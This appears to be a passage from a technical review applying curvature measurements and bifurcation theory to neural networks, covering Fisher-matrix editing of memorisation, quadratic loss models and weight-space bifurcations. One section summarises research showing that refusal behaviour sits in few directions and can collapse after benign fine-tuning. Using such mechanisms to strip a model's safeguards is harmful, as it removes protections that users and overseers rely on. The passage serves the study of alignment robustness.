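Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, ran the Lanczos algorithm for unusually many steps on a language model with 150 million parameters and resolved eigenvalues over six orders of magnitude. The small eigenvalues followed a power law, with no sign of a gap separating one flat direction from the rest.

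A normal form needs different information. One has to locate a fixed point and its critical eigenvectors u and v, then compute higher derivatives. The derivatives are less of an obstacle than they sound. If F gives the network's next state, the quadratic coefficient at a fold depends on

uᵀ(F(h + εv) − 2F(h) + F(h − εv)) / ε²,

which takes three evaluations of the network. A cubic coefficient also requires solving one system of linear equations. The harder requirement is the fixed point itself, which a transformer that reads a text once does not have. Jones could do these calculations for a language model only after putting it in an artificial loop. Sensitivities, by contrast, exist for any differentiable model.

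### Behavioural tests in language models

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) ran the best test of measured directions in a language model, in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. They estimated the Fisher matrix for individual weight matrices of OLMo-2 7B using K-FAC, an approximation that combines the correlations of a matrix's inputs with those of the gradients at its output. Each resulting direction has the form uvᵀ, like the critical direction in a recurrent network.

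In one experiment, researchers kept the directions with the most curvature in three late layers and removed the others. This reduced the share of a set of memorised passages that the model could recite exactly from 99.9% to 3.4%. The other abilities they tested also suffered, to different degrees.

| Ability | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering from a supplied text | 93–99% |
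| Recalling facts | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |

In one word problem, the edited model reproduced the original's reasoning word for word, then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220.

The directions that mattered for recitation were the flat ones. Each memorised passage is very sensitive to a few directions, but these differ between passages, so the sensitivity mostly disappears in the average. An engineer who examined only the leading directions would have missed the ones that mattered for recitation.

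The experiment shows that curvature can separate one ability from another without bifurcation theory, but curvature was not essential either. When Merullo and colleagues instead removed the smallest components of a singular value decomposition, which uses only the weights, recitation fell to 3.0%. On historical quotations, which they had not used to choose the settings, the two methods were again close, at 16.1% for K-FAC and 17.5% for singular value decomposition. They made each edit in one step, so the results do not show whether any ability disappears at a threshold.

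Evidence about safety training is less direct. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that the Fisher matrix for refusing harmful requests is concentrated in fewer directions than the one for general tasks. Alignment training shrinks its eigenvalues, and later fine-tuning on harmless data enlarges some of them again, mainly in the late layers. Refusals fell sharply after this fine-tuning, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. These results do not establish that the larger eigenvalues caused the loss of refusals, only that the two occurred together.

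Holding the leading directions fixed at the start of fine-tuning may not be enough. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* argues that even if the first steps of fine-tuning are perpendicular to the sensitive directions, the curvature of the loss can bend the path towards them. The distance moved along a sensitive direction then grows like t² at first. The paper models the damage as the square of that distance, so the damage grows like t⁴. Halfway to the step at which a model fails a safety test, the damage would be only a sixteenth of the amount that causes failure. Smooth growth in damage can therefore explain some apparently sudden failures, and the explanation uses only derivatives that an engineer can measure.

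### Predictions that need a normal form

The Fisher matrix uses only first derivatives, so it can fail to distinguish a gradual change from a jump. When μ rises slightly above zero, the pitchfork x′ = μx − x³ settles at a nearby equilibrium, while x′ = μx + x³ diverges. Yet at μ = 0, starting from x = 0.01, their sensitivities to μ after 100 time units are 0.98 and 1.02. Observing them for longer would distinguish them, since the sensitivities reach 23 and 268 by t = 4,000, but that is shortly before the second system diverges at t = 5,000. The sign of the cubic coefficient in the normal form distinguishes the two systems from the start.

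Quadratic approximations of the loss have a similar limit. Meterez and colleagues replaced a language model's loss with a convex quadratic around a checkpoint and continued training on the replacement. At a batch size of 64, a quadratic built 90% of the way through training predicted the fall in the true loss to within 10% for another 8.4% of the run, but one built 20% of the way through did so for only 0.3%. Local measurements can therefore be very accurate late in training. But a convex quadratic cannot have two separate minima, so it cannot predict a jump from one minimum to another, even if it fits the loss well locally.

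The higher terms also affect whether a change reverses at the same point. In the two-neuron network, the coefficient −5/6 predicted both edges of the hysteresis loop to within about 3%. The sensitivities of the silent state alone would not reveal that the loop existed.

A more practical use of the exponent is in estimating the distance to a threshold. Suppose an engineer measures how quickly a resting state recovers from small pushes. The rate is 0.6 at one setting and 0.4 after the setting has moved 0.05 towards the threshold. A straight line through these values puts the threshold another 0.1 away. Near a fold, though, the rate is proportional to the square root of the remaining distance, so the square of the rate falls in a straight line. It has fallen from 0.36 to 0.16, which puts the threshold 0.04 away. The first estimate would be right for a pitchfork or a transcritical bifurcation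 approached along the state at zero. The same two measurements give safety margins that differ by a factor of 2.5, depending on the type of bifurcation.

Finally, the cusp identifies a second parameter that can remove the jump, such as the temperature in Kiselev's router. Ranking the settings by sensitivity might put temperature near the top, but it would not show that raising the temperature makes the response to the other settings gradual.

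### Reading a physical bifurcation from trained weights

*Bifurcations from Weight Space* (Göbel and Cheng, 2026) uses the sensitivity of weights to locate bifurcations, but in a physical system that the networks have learned to predict. Göbel and Cheng trained small networks to forecast four well-understood systems, with a separate network for each of many parameter settings. For the Lorenz equations, a simple model of convection, they trained 800 networks at different values of a parameter ρ.

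They fine-tuned every network from the same starting network. Otherwise, networks trained at neighbouring settings could have ended up with equivalent but rearranged neurons, which would have hidden the effect of ρ. They then trained another network, JEPAWG, to generate forecasting weights for any value of ρ, and measured how fast the generated weights change with ρ.

The rate of change peaked at ρ = 24.51, with a standard deviation of 0.23 between training runs. The system's fixed points lose stability at 24.74 in a subcritical Hopf bifurcation, and chaotic motion is already stable from 24.06, so a peak slightly before the bifurcation makes sense. The weights of the original 800 networks were too noisy to show the peak. Another weight-generating network forecast the system equally well but showed no peak, so accurate forecasts do not guarantee that the weights will show a bifurcation.

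The method also detected a change in the Lorenz system in which no fixed point loses stability, so the eigenvalues at the fixed points do not reveal it. Here measuring sensitivity has an advantage over local normal forms, which cannot describe such a change.

However, the peaks do not reveal the type of bifurcation. A peak appeared both in the Lorenz system, which jumps, and in the Brusselator, a model of a chemical reaction in which oscillations grow gradually from zero. Göbel and Cheng caution that a peak shows a reorganisation of the observed motion, not necessarily a bifurcation, and that its position depends on how one writes the parameter. They also describe earlier work by Bury and colleagues, who predicted the type of an approaching bifurcation from a time series using classifiers trained on simulations of the normal forms.

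Göbel and Cheng varied a property of the physical system, such as ρ, and observed how the weights changed when the networks had to predict different motion. The direction in which the weights move shows how a forecaster adapts when the physics changes. It does not show which change to one network's weights would make that network's own behaviour jump, which is what the engineer needs to know. Finding that out would require varying the weights and observing the network's behaviour.
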